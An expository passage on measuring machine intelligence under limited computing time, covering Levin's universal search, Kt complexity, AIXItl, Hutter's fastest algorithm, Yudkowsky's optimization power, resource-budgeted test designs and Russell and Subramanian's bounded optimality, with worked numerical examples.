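A definition has to account for running time to separate Nora from Omar. Computer scientists usually compare running times by how fast they grow as a problem gets larger, and ignore constant factors. By this standard, a method that takes 5*n*³ steps to seat *n* guests is as good as one that takes *n*³, because it is only five times slower however many guests there are. Blind enumeration is worse, because 2^*n* divided by *n*³ grows without limit.

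A definition based on this standard might rank an agent first if, for every kind of problem, it is as fast as any other agent up to a constant factor. Nora and Omar would still tie, since he always takes a million times as long as she does. A more serious difficulty is that the constant can be any size, so enumeration can still meet the standard. One short program meets it for every problem with a fast checker, and it does so by trying every possible program instead of every possible answer.

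### Levin's universal search

In *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, Leonid Levin (1973) stated that every search problem has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term. The two-page paper became famous instead for its theory of NP-complete problems, which Levin had developed in Moscow while others were doing the same in North America. According to *levins great discoveries* (2011), Levin did not indicate how the optimal algorithm worked, and one historian of the subject claimed that readers overlooked it in their excitement about the rest of the paper.

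Levin said in a 2021 talk, *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, that his teacher Andrei Kolmogorov found the optimal search too abstract. Levin said he published it only after he had run into trouble with the Communist authorities and friends advised him to get everything into print while he still could.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes the search as follows:

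1. Run all possible programs in parallel, each written as a string of 0s and 1s.
2. Give a program of *l* bits a share of 2^(−*l*) of the computing time. A 10-bit program gets one step in every 1,024, and an 11-bit program gets one in every 2,048.
3. Whenever a program produces an output, run the checker on it. Stop if the output passes, and otherwise carry on with the remaining programs.

As with dovetailing, programs that run forever can't hold up the search.

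The shares must not add up to more than the whole. There are 1,024 strings of 10 bits, so if each were a program, they would use up all the time and leave none for programs of other lengths. The search therefore needs a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. For example, if the only programs were 0, 10, 110 and 111, their shares would be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

Hutter also describes a simpler schedule by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, in which a program's share of the steps depends on its place in a list. The first program runs on every second step, the second on every second remaining step, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The third program runs on steps 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36. If it needs five steps to find and check the answer, the search ends by step 36.

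Each program's share of the steps determines the time limit for Levin's version. Suppose a program of *l* bits takes *t* steps to find a correct answer, including the steps the checker needs to confirm it. The program gets one step in every 2^*l*, so it finishes after about 2^*l* × *t* steps of the whole search. The search ends sooner if another program finds a correct answer first.

The factor 2^*l* depends on the length of the program, not the size of the problem, so it is the same for six guests as for six million. The limit also holds for every program that solves the problem, including the fastest, even if nobody has discovered it. *the best algorithm ever* (2023) gives the example of factoring numbers into primes. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for this on an ordinary computer, but if one exists, Levin's search already factors in polynomial time. By the growth standard, there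 would be no point in looking for a better method.

Like the blind enumerator, the search needs a checker and can't establish that a problem has no solution.

### A hundred bits and one second

A hundred bits hold about 12 characters of ordinary text. If a program of this length could solve a problem and check the solution in one second, Levin's search might take 2^100 seconds, or about 4 × 10^22 years, which is roughly three trillion times the age of the universe.

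| Length of a program that needs one second | Its share of the time | Time limit for the whole search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | 1 in a million | 12 days |
| 30 bits | 1 in a billion | 34 years |
| 40 bits | 1 in a trillion | 35,000 years |
| 100 bits | 1 in 10^30 | 4 × 10^22 years |

Few useful programs are as short as 100 bits. If the host's method takes 2,000 bits, as supposed earlier, the factor is 2^2,000, or about 10^602. The limit of 2^2,000 × *n*³ steps falls below the 2^*n* checks of blind enumeration only when the party has more than about 2,030 guests, and at that size both numbers exceed 10^600.

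For smaller parties, the search would probably find the answer by luck before it found the host's method. A program that only prints one particular seating of 200 guests needs slightly more than 200 bits, far fewer than the host's method needs. Levin's search would reach it in somewhat more than 2^200 steps, so it would be no faster than trying the seatings one by one.

In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, the computer scientist Luca Trevisan (2010) asked whether the slowdown could be polynomial in the length of the program instead of exponential. It probably can't, because any answer of *n* bits can be printed by a program of little more than *n* bits. A search with only a polynomial slowdown would therefore take polynomial time to find any answer that can be checked quickly, including solutions to the three-table puzzle and every other problem in NP.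 Most experts think that is impossible.

### Kt complexity

The time limit 2^*l* × *t* equals 2^(*l* + log₂ *t*), so the difficulty of finding an answer depends on the sum *l* + log₂ *t*. Levin's Kt complexity is the smallest value of this sum among all programs that produce the answer from the problem, where *t* includes the time for the check. For the 100-bit program on a machine that runs a billion steps a second, log₂ *t* is about 30, so the answer's Kt complexity is at most 130.

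Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter use to weight environments, counts only a program's length. Suppose one program of 100 bits produces an answer in 2^60 steps, another of 130 bits produces it in 2^10 steps, and no other program gives the answer a lower Kolmogorov or Kt complexity. The answer's Kolmogorov complexity is 100, from the first program, and its Kt complexity is 140, from the second. Levin's search reaches the answer about a million times sooner through the second program than through the first.

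Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt can be computed. With Kolmogorov complexity, we can't rule out a shorter description of a string while some shorter program is still running, because that program might yet print the string. With Kt, we only have to wait a limited time, because a program of *l* bits that has run for more than 2^(*k*−*l*) steps can no longer achieve a total of *k* or less.

Levin's 1984 paper *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* describes the optimal search as trying candidates in order of increasing Kt instead of increasing length. The British Museum algorithm started with the shortest proofs, but Levin remarked in his talk that a shorter proof may be much harder to find. He also pointed out that Kt applies to single problems, so one can ask how hard it is to find a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, while a growth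 rate only describes an infinite family of problems.

### A computable version of AIXI

AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, is uncomputable, so Hutter designed a version that a computer could run. He called it AIXI*tl* because it competes only with agents whose programs have at most *l* bits and take at most *t* steps per cycle. Before its first action, it generates every string of a certain length and keeps those that prove some program never overestimates the expected reward of its actions. Without this requirement, a bad program could win by predicting a huge reward.

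In each cycle, AIXI*tl* runs every surviving program of at most *l* bits for up to *t* steps. Each program outputs an action and a claimed reward for it, and the agent takes the action with the highest claimed reward. Hutter proved that AIXI*tl*'s claimed reward is always at least as high as that of any competitor that has a short enough proof.

Each cycle takes computing time on the order of 2^*l* × *t*. With *l* = 100 and *t* = one second, the agent would again need around 4 × 10^22 years, this time for each action. Hutter called the factor 2^*l* "unreasonably large". The initial search for proofs takes time on the order of *p*² × 2^*p*, where *p* is the length of the proofs in bits. He expected this search to take much longer still, because a proof about a program is typically far longer than the program.

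Hutter concluded that if some program of *l* bits and *t* steps outperforms human intelligence, then AIXI*tl* will too, in the same time up to a constant factor. Anyone who ignores constant factors would have to say that he had more or less solved artificial intelligence by 2003. Hutter himself claimed only to have reduced the problem to "(mere) computational questions".

### Five times slower than the best

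Hutter's 2002 algorithm avoids the large multiplying factor. It also works without a checker, on any problem with a precise specification. Instead of testing outputs, it looks for a proof that a program always gives the right answer. It runs three processes at once:

- The first takes 10 per cent of the time. It goes through all possible proofs, looking for ones that show that some program solves the problem and never exceeds a certain time limit.
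- The second also takes 10 per cent. It calculates what these time limits are for the case at hand.
- The third takes the other 80 per cent. It runs the program with the lowest limit found so far for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a program finishes.

Restarting with doubled allowances wastes up to three quarters of the third process's time, and this process has only 80 per cent of the total, so the algorithm takes up to 4/0.8 = 5 times as long as the program it is running. Hutter proved that for every program *p* whose correctness and time limit have a proof, the running time on an input *x* is at most

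5 × *t*ₚ(*x*) + *d*ₚ × (the time needed to calculate *t*ₚ(*x*)) + *c*ₚ.

Here *t*ₚ(*x*) is the program's time limit, and *d*ₚ and *c*ₚ do not depend on *x*. Calculating a limit such as *n*³ is usually much quicker than running the program, so for large enough inputs, only the factor of 5 matters.

The inputs have to be very large, though. The constant *d*ₚ is exponential in the combined length of the program and its time limit, and *c*ₚ is exponential in the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, *c*ₚ is almost 10^303 steps, not counting the work of checking each proof. For a method that takes *n*³ steps, this constant is larger than the rest of the running time until there are around 10^101 guests, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

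Hutter acknowledged that a large constant factor can make an algorithm impractical. He gave the example of a method for multiplying *n* × *n* tables of numbers that takes about *n*^2.81 steps instead of 2*n*³, and wrote that nobody used it because its constant made it slower than the standard method at every practical size. The constants in his own algorithm were far larger. He described his work as a warning about the usual notation for growth rates, in which even 10^42 counts as a constant.

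### What the constant hides

Universality alone doesn't guarantee that a machine will find the right program. Levin's search does if there is a checker, but it multiplies the running time by the factor 2^*l*. Researchers put most of their effort into finding good methods, and a standard that ignores constants counts none of that effort.

The standard also fails on any problem of fixed size. Chess is finite, so an exhaustive search and a grandmaster both take a constant amount of time. Growth rates can distinguish the two only if we generalize chess to ever larger boards.

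Some constant factors are harmless. A faster brain would make up for Omar's factor of a million, and Russell and Subramanian's "asymptotic bounded optimality" deliberately allows a constant factor in the speed of the machine. But no conceivable machine is fast enough to make up for a factor of 2^2,000.

Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He observed that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, not for "writing math articles", yet people prove Fermat's theorem. He concluded that we must have efficient and fairly universal ways of guessing built in. Each wasted bit in a program doubles the search time, so the constant depends heavily on how concisely the language expresses useful ideas. People largely agree on which ideas are neat or cumbersome.

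Levin calls this last point "just a feeling". He has turned his doubt into an open mathematical question: is there an algorithm for a problem like the three-table puzzle that no other algorithm can beat by a factor of ten on any infinite set of cases? His example of mathematicians is weaker evidence, because they begin their search with centuries of other people's results and with brains shaped by evolution.

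### How knowledge shortens the search

One can treat a program's share of the search time as the probability that it is the right one. Levin's search gives a program of *l* bits a probability of 2^(−*l*), but the same argument works for any other probabilities. If the right program has probability *m* and needs *t* steps, the search takes about *t*/*m* steps. Knowledge that makes the right program 2^*k* times as likely cuts the time by a factor of 2^*k*.

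For the 100-bit program that needs one second, 70 bits of knowledge cut the search from 4 × 10^22 years to 34 years. Another 20 bits reduce it to 17 minutes.

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) applies the idea to sequences of actions. In a maze with 30 forks, each with a left and a right turn, a policy with no knowledge of the maze gives the correct route a probability of 2^(−30). Dividing the route's length by its probability gives a limit of roughly 30 billion steps. If the policy learns from experience to give the correct turn a probability of 90 per cent at each fork, the route has a probability of about 4 per cent, and the limit falls to about 700 steps.

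Experience can also slow a search down. The programs' probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so making some programs more likely makes others less likely, and a misleading education can make the right program take much longer to find. An agent can limit the slowdown to a factor of two by spending half its time on the search it would have run without that education.

### Learning as saved time

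In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025), Achille and Soatto of Amazon Web Services built a theory of learning on this relationship. They consider only problems whose solutions a program can check, such as proving theorems or writing code that must pass a set of tests. An agent can always solve these by brute force, so learning can only reduce the time it takes.

Achille and Soatto first needed a fair way to measure time for systems that make random choices, as language models do. A program searching for a secret string of *n* bits could guess the first *k* bits and try every possibility for the rest. This would take only 2^(*n*−*k*) steps, but it would succeed with probability 2^(−*k*). They divide the number of steps by the probability of success, which gives 2^*n*, the same as trying every string, so guessing doesn't make the program count as faster.

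With this measure, the base-2 logarithm of the speed-up from training equals the number of bits by which the training data shorten the description of the solution. A hint of 10 useful bits therefore makes the search 1,024 times faster. For example, a mathematician who often repeats the same steps can turn them into a named theorem. The name is shorter than the steps, so she is more likely to try them in later proofs. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the equation follows by simple algebra from their definition of time.

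Training in a simple world can speed an agent up only by a limited factor. If a 50-bit program could generate all the tasks an agent meets, then no amount of past data could make the agent faster by a factor of much more than 2^50. The speedup has no such limit in a complicated world with endless reusable facts.

The theory also implies that an agent with enough computing power doesn't need to learn anything. If a task takes 2^100 steps without learning and the agent may use 2^60, it must have acquired at least 40 bits of relevant information. With 2^90 steps it needs only 10 bits, and with 2^100 it needs none. Achille and Soatto call an agent with that much computing power a "savant" because it gets perfect scores by brute force, without insight. They warn that plotting accuracy against model size can therefore be misleading, and they propose subtracting a penalty for time from the reward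 during training.

This theoretical limit shows that an agent with a huge budget could do without learning, but not that larger models actually learn less. A budget of 2^100 steps is far beyond any real machine. The warning is more relevant on easier tasks, where brute force is feasible and an agent could get a perfect score without having learned anything.

### Hard in theory, easy in practice

Growth rates can also make a problem look harder than it is. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues this in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replying to people who think computational complexity will keep AI from far surpassing humans. The technology writer Ramez Naam, for example, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70 per cent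 as intelligent as the AI itself.

Gwern objects that complexity results usually concern exact solutions in the worst case, while real problems rarely require exact solutions or worst-case guarantees. For the travelling salesman problem, every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, out of more than 10^386,000 possible routes. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, they found a route at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

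He also points out that two agents can face the same growth rate and still differ greatly in what they achieve because of constant factors, which the theory leaves out. Better code and specialized hardware can make a program thousands of times faster. He similarly objects to the argument that humans can understand whatever an AI can because both are Turing-complete. An ant with billions of years and "galaxies of notebooks" might be able to understand human civilization, he writes, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, and no such ant will ever exist.

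Approximation doesn't help with every problem. A number that almost divides an encryption key is useless to a codebreaker, so factoring remains an obstacle. But Gwern notes that intelligence agencies often get around it by stealing the key or tampering with the computer before it reaches its owner.

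## Should performance be divided by resources or measured within a budget?

If constant factors matter, a definition of intelligence has to account for the actual number of steps or seconds an agent uses. One way is to divide the agent's results by the resources it used, as a car's fuel economy divides distance by fuel. The other is to set a resource budget and measure how much the agent achieves within it. The two methods can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

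### Optimization power

Dividing performance by resources requires a number for performance. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He counts the possible outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it achieved, and divides by the total number of possible outcomes. The agent's optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by this share, so a smaller share means more power. If the share is one in a million, the agent has about 20 bits.

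In the seating puzzle, suppose the host wants as few quarrelling pairs as possible to share a table. The 64 seatings then rank as follows:

| Quarrelling pairs sharing a table | Seatings | Seatings at least as good | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 bits |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 3.4 bits |
| 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.7 bits |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 0.5 bits |
| 4 | 14 | 58 | 0.1 bits |
| 5 | 4 | 62 | 0.05 bits |
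| 6 | 2 | 64 | 0 bits |

A correct seating is one of the best 2 out of 64, or 1 in 32, so it scores 5 bits. Putting everyone at the same table scores 0 bits, because every other seating is at least as good.

The measure can compare agents that want different things, but an observer has to know what each of them wants. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses would count as 30 bits of optimization if some mind had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky therefore proposes assuming a mind with certain preferences only if this gives a shorter description of what one observes. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* pointed out that someone also has to decide how to count outcomes that don't come in separate units. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can calculate the exact number of bits for most real problems.

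Optimization power does not depend on the time taken. If the quarrels link all 200 guests at a large party, directly or through others, at most two seatings are correct. When a correct seating exists, the host and the blind enumerator therefore both achieve 199 bits. A commenter on *Optimization* noted that unless the measure accounts for time, resources or the number of attempts, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search.

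### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky therefore proposed dividing optimization power by the resources used. A senior AI researcher had suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought this counted resources as achievements. He quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that programmers should regard lines of code as "lines spent", not "lines produced".

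The ratio separates the host from the enumerator. With 200 guests, the host's method takes at most 8 million steps, so it achieves at least one bit per 40,000 steps. The enumerator may need 1.6 × 10^60 checks, or about 8 × 10^57 per bit.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that "dividing by the resources used" made little sense. He recommended a production function, which relates a system's output on a task to its inputs and features. For example, a farm's harvest depends on land, labour and fertilizer. The first bag of fertilizer may add a tonne of wheat while the tenth adds nothing, so dividing the harvest by the number of bags gives little idea of how much another bag would add. Economists instead ask how much the output changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

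In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky agreed that his ratio was naive and gave a counterexample. One mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations, and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second mind was probably better designed.

A comparison with blind search supports this. Random guessing needs about 2^40, or 1.1 trillion, attempts on average to hit a 40-bit target. If each attempt took one operation, the first mind would hardly be better than guessing. An 80-bit target takes about 1.2 × 10^24 guesses, so the second mind would be 600 billion times as fast. The ratio doesn't reflect this difference because bits are logarithmic. Each additional bit doubles the work of a blind search but adds the same amount to the score.

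Yudkowsky doubted that production functions would solve the problem. He replied that the change in output per extra unit of input is also a ratio, and it did not seem to him much less naive. Inputs of different kinds also need a common unit. Economists can use market prices, but someone has to work out what things are worth before the market can set a price. If a mind prefers two units of processing power to one unit of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is twice as valuable or the mind is bad at using its processor.

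He introduced resources mainly to keep natural selection, with its 10^44 experiments, from looking as intelligent as human engineers. That only requires knowing which of them does better with the same resources. He conceded that he might have to settle for "a partial ordering among intelligences", in which some pairs have no ranking.

Suppose three programs solve the same problem. Program A takes 10 seconds and one gigabyte of memory, B takes 20 seconds and two gigabytes, and C takes 5 seconds and four gigabytes. A ranks above B because it uses less time and less memory. But ranking A against C requires deciding how many seconds a gigabyte is worth.

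### Ten million zeros

A commenter called Toby asked Yudkowsky to compare two tasks that each require a string of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ, and in the second, the string must be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song.

Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings solve the first task, all 0s and all 1s, so either one counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. (Yudkowsky's reply calls this the "alternating-bits problem", and the count would be the same if the bits had to alternate.) Far more strings make a pleasant song, so the second task counts for fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code solve the first task, while composing a song is hard.

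Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the short program at once and don't notice the work of inventing it. If someone could only try random strings and learn whether each was right, finding all 0s would be harder than finding a song. He distinguished optimization power from "impressiveness", which depends on how easily humans find a solution. Similarly, Deep Blue has to search for good moves in every game, but its programmers only had to write the program once.

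This answer is consistent, but it makes optimization power a measure of the target rather than of the agent's skill. Another commenter pointed out that the answer also depends on the checker returning only a yes or no. If the checker gave partial credit, one could correct the string bit by bit, as Dawkins's program corrected its phrase, and the song would again be the harder task.

Dividing performance by resources makes the difficulty worse. A program that prints 10 million zeros takes about 10 million steps, so it achieves about one bit per step. The host gets 5 bits for solving the six-guest puzzle, which takes her up to 216 steps, so her rate may be as low as about 0.023 bits per step. By this ratio, the program may be more than 40 times as intelligent as she is.

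### Hyperactive agents

The ratio can also be high for an agent that hardly tries. Suppose a program tosses a coin for each of the six guests and never checks the result. Averaged over all 64 seatings, it achieves about 0.97 bits in six steps, or 0.16 bits per step. That is seven times the host's ratio if she takes all 216 steps, although the program finds a correct seating only once in 32 parties.

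Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, proposed a measure of the same type. His "pragmatic general intelligence" measures how well an agent achieves goals in various environments, weighted by how probable those goals and environments are. It is meant to fit humans and practical AI systems, which are partly specialized, better than Legg and Hutter's measure does. A second version, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", adjusts this score for the computing resources the agent used.

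In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) call weighting performance by resources "seriously flawed" and cite Goertzel's measure as a simple example. They object that "hyperactive" agents can exploit this approach by acting randomly and extremely fast, since their high speed multiplies the little that each action earns.

For example, a guesser might answer in a millisecond and be right 1 per cent of the time, while a careful agent takes a second and is right 90 per cent of the time. In one second, the guesser gives 1,000 answers and gets about 10 right, while the careful agent averages 0.9 right answers. The guesser therefore scores about 11 times higher on successes per second.

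The guesser is sometimes better. If the task is to open a combination lock, the lock checks each answer, and a wrong one wastes only the time it took. With an independent 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt, the guesser needs 100 attempts on average and opens the lock in a tenth of a second, while the careful agent takes 1.1 seconds.

But this advantage disappears if checking is slow. If each check takes a second, the guesser needs about 100 seconds to find a right answer and the careful agent about 2.2. Without a checker, the guesser's 10 right answers are of little use, because nobody can tell them apart from the 990 wrong ones.

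Penalties for failure also change the result. Suppose a success earns 1 point and a failure loses *c* points. In a second, the guesser scores 10 − 990*c* and the careful agent scores 0.9 − 0.1*c*. The careful agent scores higher once *c* exceeds 0.0092, which is about 1 per cent of the reward for a success. A doctor's or a driver's mistakes warrant a far larger penalty than that. Successes per second are therefore a bad measure of general intelligence, though a reasonable one for picking locks.

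### A budget instead of a ratio

Schaul and colleagues prefer to give every agent the same total time, *T*, for a task. They would measure *T* in something like processor instructions, so that the result depends as little as possible on the hardware. Each task is a game that always ends, and one play of the game is an episode.

The agent divides its time between a learning phase, where rewards don't count, and an evaluation phase. It chooses when to switch, and it can't go back. The game restarts at the switch, since otherwise an agent could switch just before a success it saw coming. The agent's score is the average reward over the episodes it completes in the evaluation phase. If it completes none, its score is the reward it has earned in that phase, and if it never switches, its score is zero.

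The average removes the advantage of acting quickly and at random. The guesser now scores 0.01 and the careful agent 0.9, no matter how many episodes each completes.

A separate learning phase lets an agent try the risky experiments from which it could learn the most. If every attempt counted, it would have to avoid them. An agent gains nothing by pretending to be bad during this phase, whereas measuring improvement would favor the agent that best hid its skill at the beginning. The learning phase also allows a fair comparison of very different agents. One that works out its moves by reasoning can skip it, while one that evolves its strategy can spend most of the time trying out variants and enter the best one.

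Averaging reward over episodes hardly rewards speed once an agent is fast enough to finish. An agent that completes one episode gets the same score as an agent that completes a thousand if their average rewards are equal. Schaul and colleagues suggest two remedies. A game can give more reward for finishing sooner, or it can continue while the agent decides, with the agent automatically "passing" in the meantime. The second remedy is like the clock with one-second cycles that would have separated the host from the internal enumerator. They prefer it because the penalty for slowness then depends on the game, so an agent that decides slowly crashes in a driving game but may lose nothing in a gardening game.

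### Stopping while ahead

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes another way to exploit averages. Its environments give rewards between −1 and 1, and random actions earn 0 on average. Suppose each random action earns either 1 or −1 with equal probability, and an agent acts at random until its average reward is positive, then stops. Half the time, it stops after one action with a perfect average of 1. Otherwise, it keeps acting quickly until its average becomes positive, then stops to preserve that average.

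The same trick would work under Schaul and colleagues' rules in a game that waits for the agent. If the guesser stopped playing after its first success, its expected average would rise from 1 per cent to about 4.7 per cent. In a game that doesn't wait, the next episode would run without it and count as a failure.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe solve this by counting fewer of an agent's actions the earlier it stops. If an agent makes *n* actions in a period of length τ, and the last one comes at time *t*, only the first *n* × *t*/τ of them count, rounded down. An agent that makes 10 actions and stops halfway through the period is judged on its first five. An agent that stops after a single lucky action in the first millisecond of a one-second period scores zero, because that action doesn't count.

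Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's larger problem was choosing the time limit. They wanted one test for any agent, whether it reacts in microseconds or hours, and a limit that suits a fast agent would be absurd for a slow one. Psychologists often measure speed and intelligence separately because dull people seem unable to solve many hard problems however long they have. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought this was probably true but didn't think it made the two independent. An agent that quickly finds a reasonable action and improves it with more time seems more adaptable than one that produces nothing good for a long while.

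Their solution was a test that starts at microseconds and gets longer. It works as follows:

1. The agent spends one microsecond in a very simple environment.
2. If its average reward is positive, the next environment is more complex. If it is negative, the next one is simpler.
3. The time allowed grows by half, and the agent enters an environment it hasn't seen before.
4. This continues until someone stops the test. The score is the average reward over all the environments so far.

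They call this an anytime test because it gives a score whenever it ends, and the score is more reliable the longer the test runs. To keep the environments from being slow, they measure complexity with a variant of Levin's Kt, which counts a program's running time as well as its length.

The environments quickly get longer. The 36th is the first that lasts more than a second, and the 47th lasts about two minutes. The first 47 together take just over six minutes. A person who needs a second to react can't act in any of the first 35, so they score zero in each.

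These zeros count in the average. Suppose the person would earn 0.5 in every environment that lasts long enough. After 47 environments, the person's score is 0.13, because only 12 of them were long enough. An agent that earned 0.5 in all 47 would score 0.5. After a year, the person would have had time to act in 40 of 75 environments and would score 0.27. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that the length of the test determines how much speed matters. In a test lasting microseconds, only extremely fast agents can score.

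### Smith's score over time

In *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* (2006), the mathematician Warren Smith proposed a test without a fixed time limit. One program generates problems and another scores the answers. The agent can submit as many answers to a problem as it likes, but only the last one before it asks for the next problem counts. Its intelligence on this test is its total score as a function of time *T*.

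In this test, the only penalty for a failure is lost time. If each problem is worth one point and scoring takes no time, the guesser will have about 36,000 points after an hour and the careful agent about 3,240. This is reasonable because Smith's test always provides a checker.

In his report of June 2006, Smith requires the programs that generate problems and check answers to run in polynomial time, but solving the problems may be much harder. Legg and Hutter's objection that he allowed only problems solvable in polynomial time therefore doesn't fit that report. Apart from some technical details, Smith identifies the allowed problems with the class NP, which includes the three-table seating puzzle. An agent that found a fast method for that puzzle would score very well.

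Smith excludes any task that needs a human judge, such as composing a good tune. He also requires that an intelligence avoid "ridiculously large amounts of time or memory", which is his answer to Block's lookup table. But he criticizes Lenat and Feigenbaum for requiring agents to find solutions "rapidly" in any huge search space. He says humans wouldn't be intelligent by that standard, since they can't crack modern encryption.

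Smith notes that one agent may start out weaker than another, overtake it later, and then fall behind again. To get a single ranking, he calls an agent more intelligent if it does at least as well on every test, and better on some, as *T* goes to infinity. This discards most of the information in the scores. An agent that trails another for 10^34 years and then stays ahead forever would count as more intelligent.

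### One number or a curve?

Rankings can also reverse within a fraction of a second. Suppose an exponential method takes 2^*n* steps to seat *n* guests and a polynomial method takes 10^6 × *n*². With 29 guests, the exponential method needs about 537 million steps and the polynomial one 841 million. With 30, the exponential method needs about 1,074 million and the polynomial one 900 million. The exponential method is faster for up to 29 guests and slower for any larger number.

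The best method therefore depends on the budget:

| Budget in steps | Largest party, exponential method | Largest party, polynomial method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 19 guests | 1 guest |
| 10^8 | 26 guests | 10 guests |
| 10^9 | 29 guests | 31 guests |
| 10^12 | 39 guests | 1,000 guests |
| 10^15 | 49 guests | 31,622 guests |

The polynomial method overtakes the exponential method at 900 million steps, or 0.9 seconds on a laptop running a billion steps a second. Dividing performance by resources doesn't avoid this reversal, since the exponential method achieves more bits per step for a party of 20 and the polynomial method achieves more for a party of 40.

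Giving each budget a weight turns such a table into a single number. Schaul and colleagues describe a scheme that gives half the tests a budget of *T*₀, a quarter 2*T*₀, an eighth 4*T*₀, and so on. Which method scores higher depends on *T*₀. If the score is the size of the largest party, the exponential method averages 20 guests and the polynomial method about 1.5 when *T*₀ is a million steps. When *T*₀ is a billion steps, the averages are 30 and about 53.

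Hernández-Orallo and Dowe face the same difficulty with the complexity of environments. They draw imaginary score curves for four agents and remark that each curve contains too much information to summarize easily in one number. If most of the weight goes to simple environments, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, agent 4 comes first and agent 2 second. If all the weight goes to extremely complex ones, agents 1, 3 and 4 tie at 0.2 and agent 2 comes last at 0.15. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe still want a single score, and treat the results at different levels of complexity as extra information about how the test went.

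A curve of performance against budget is the better way to show the effect of time. It is a production function with one input, which is close to what Hanson asked for. It also gives Yudkowsky's partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if its curve is never lower and sometimes higher. If the curves cross, neither agent is better at every budget, which a single number would hide. Someone still has to choose the tasks, and adding memory as a second resource turns the curve into a surface. But anyone with a particular task can read off the result at their budget. For example, with 100 million steps and 20 guests, the host should use the exponential method.

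## What is the best an agent can do with limited computing time?

Choosing between the exponential and the polynomial method for a party means comparing two programs on one machine. One could also compare every program the machine can run and pick the one that does best. Russell and Subramanian proposed this standard, which they called bounded optimality, as the goal of artificial intelligence. It grew out of earlier attempts to describe rational choice for people with limited time to think.

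### Simon and Good on the cost of thinking

Economists traditionally assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible results weighted by their likelihood. To buy a used car this way, someone would have to compare every car for sale and estimate each one's chance of breaking down. In 1955, Herbert Simon, one of the designers of the Logic Theorist, proposed a more realistic kind of rationality that fits "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term "bounded rationality" to his 1957 work.

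Simon mainly studied "satisficing", which means searching until an option meets a preset standard, called an aspiration level. A car buyer, for example, might take the first car that costs less than $8,000 and passes an inspection. Russell and Subramanian thought satisficing helped to describe how people and firms behave but gave no general method for designing an agent. Researchers could calculate the best aspiration level for some problems, but they took the rest of the agent's design as given.

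In 1971, the statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type II car buyer would stop looking if inspecting one more car would save $30 on average but take an evening that the buyer values at $50.

### Four standards for one chess position

Suppose a chess program has ten seconds to choose among 30 legal moves and needs one second to examine each. Sacrificing the queen wins by force, but only after a long series of moves, while a quiet rook move keeps a small advantage. Russell and Subramanian distinguish four standards for judging the program.

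At every instant, a perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. If the best move in a chess game is to sacrifice the queen, a perfectly rational program would do so immediately. No real program can meet this standard in general, because choosing a move takes time.

Calculative rationality requires only that the program eventually returns the move that was right when it started thinking. A program that works through every continuation will choose the sacrifice, but if it takes 10^50 times too long, as in Russell and Subramanian's estimate, it will need about 3 × 10^43 years. White will lose on time long before then.

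Metalevel rationality, Russell and Subramanian's interpretation of Good's type II, requires the best combination of calculations and move that fits into the ten seconds. A program that meets this standard examines only the lines that lead it to choose the sacrifice, then plays it. They expect such a program to choose the perfectly rational move in most cases, though partly by accident, since further calculation might have led it to a different move.

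Bounded optimality depends on a program's results over all the games it is likely to play. A bounded-optimal program might choose the rook move here and miss the win, because a program that looked for such deep sacrifices in every position might score fewer points overall.

### Why optimizing deliberation leads to a regress

The program has time to examine only ten of its 30 moves, and there are about 30 million ways to choose which ten. Comparing all these ways would take far longer than examining all 30 moves. Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding what to think about is often harder than making the original decision.

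A third level could decide how much time to spend choosing the ten moves. But that decision takes time too, so a fourth level would have to limit the third, and so on. An agent that had to optimize its thinking at every level would never make a move.

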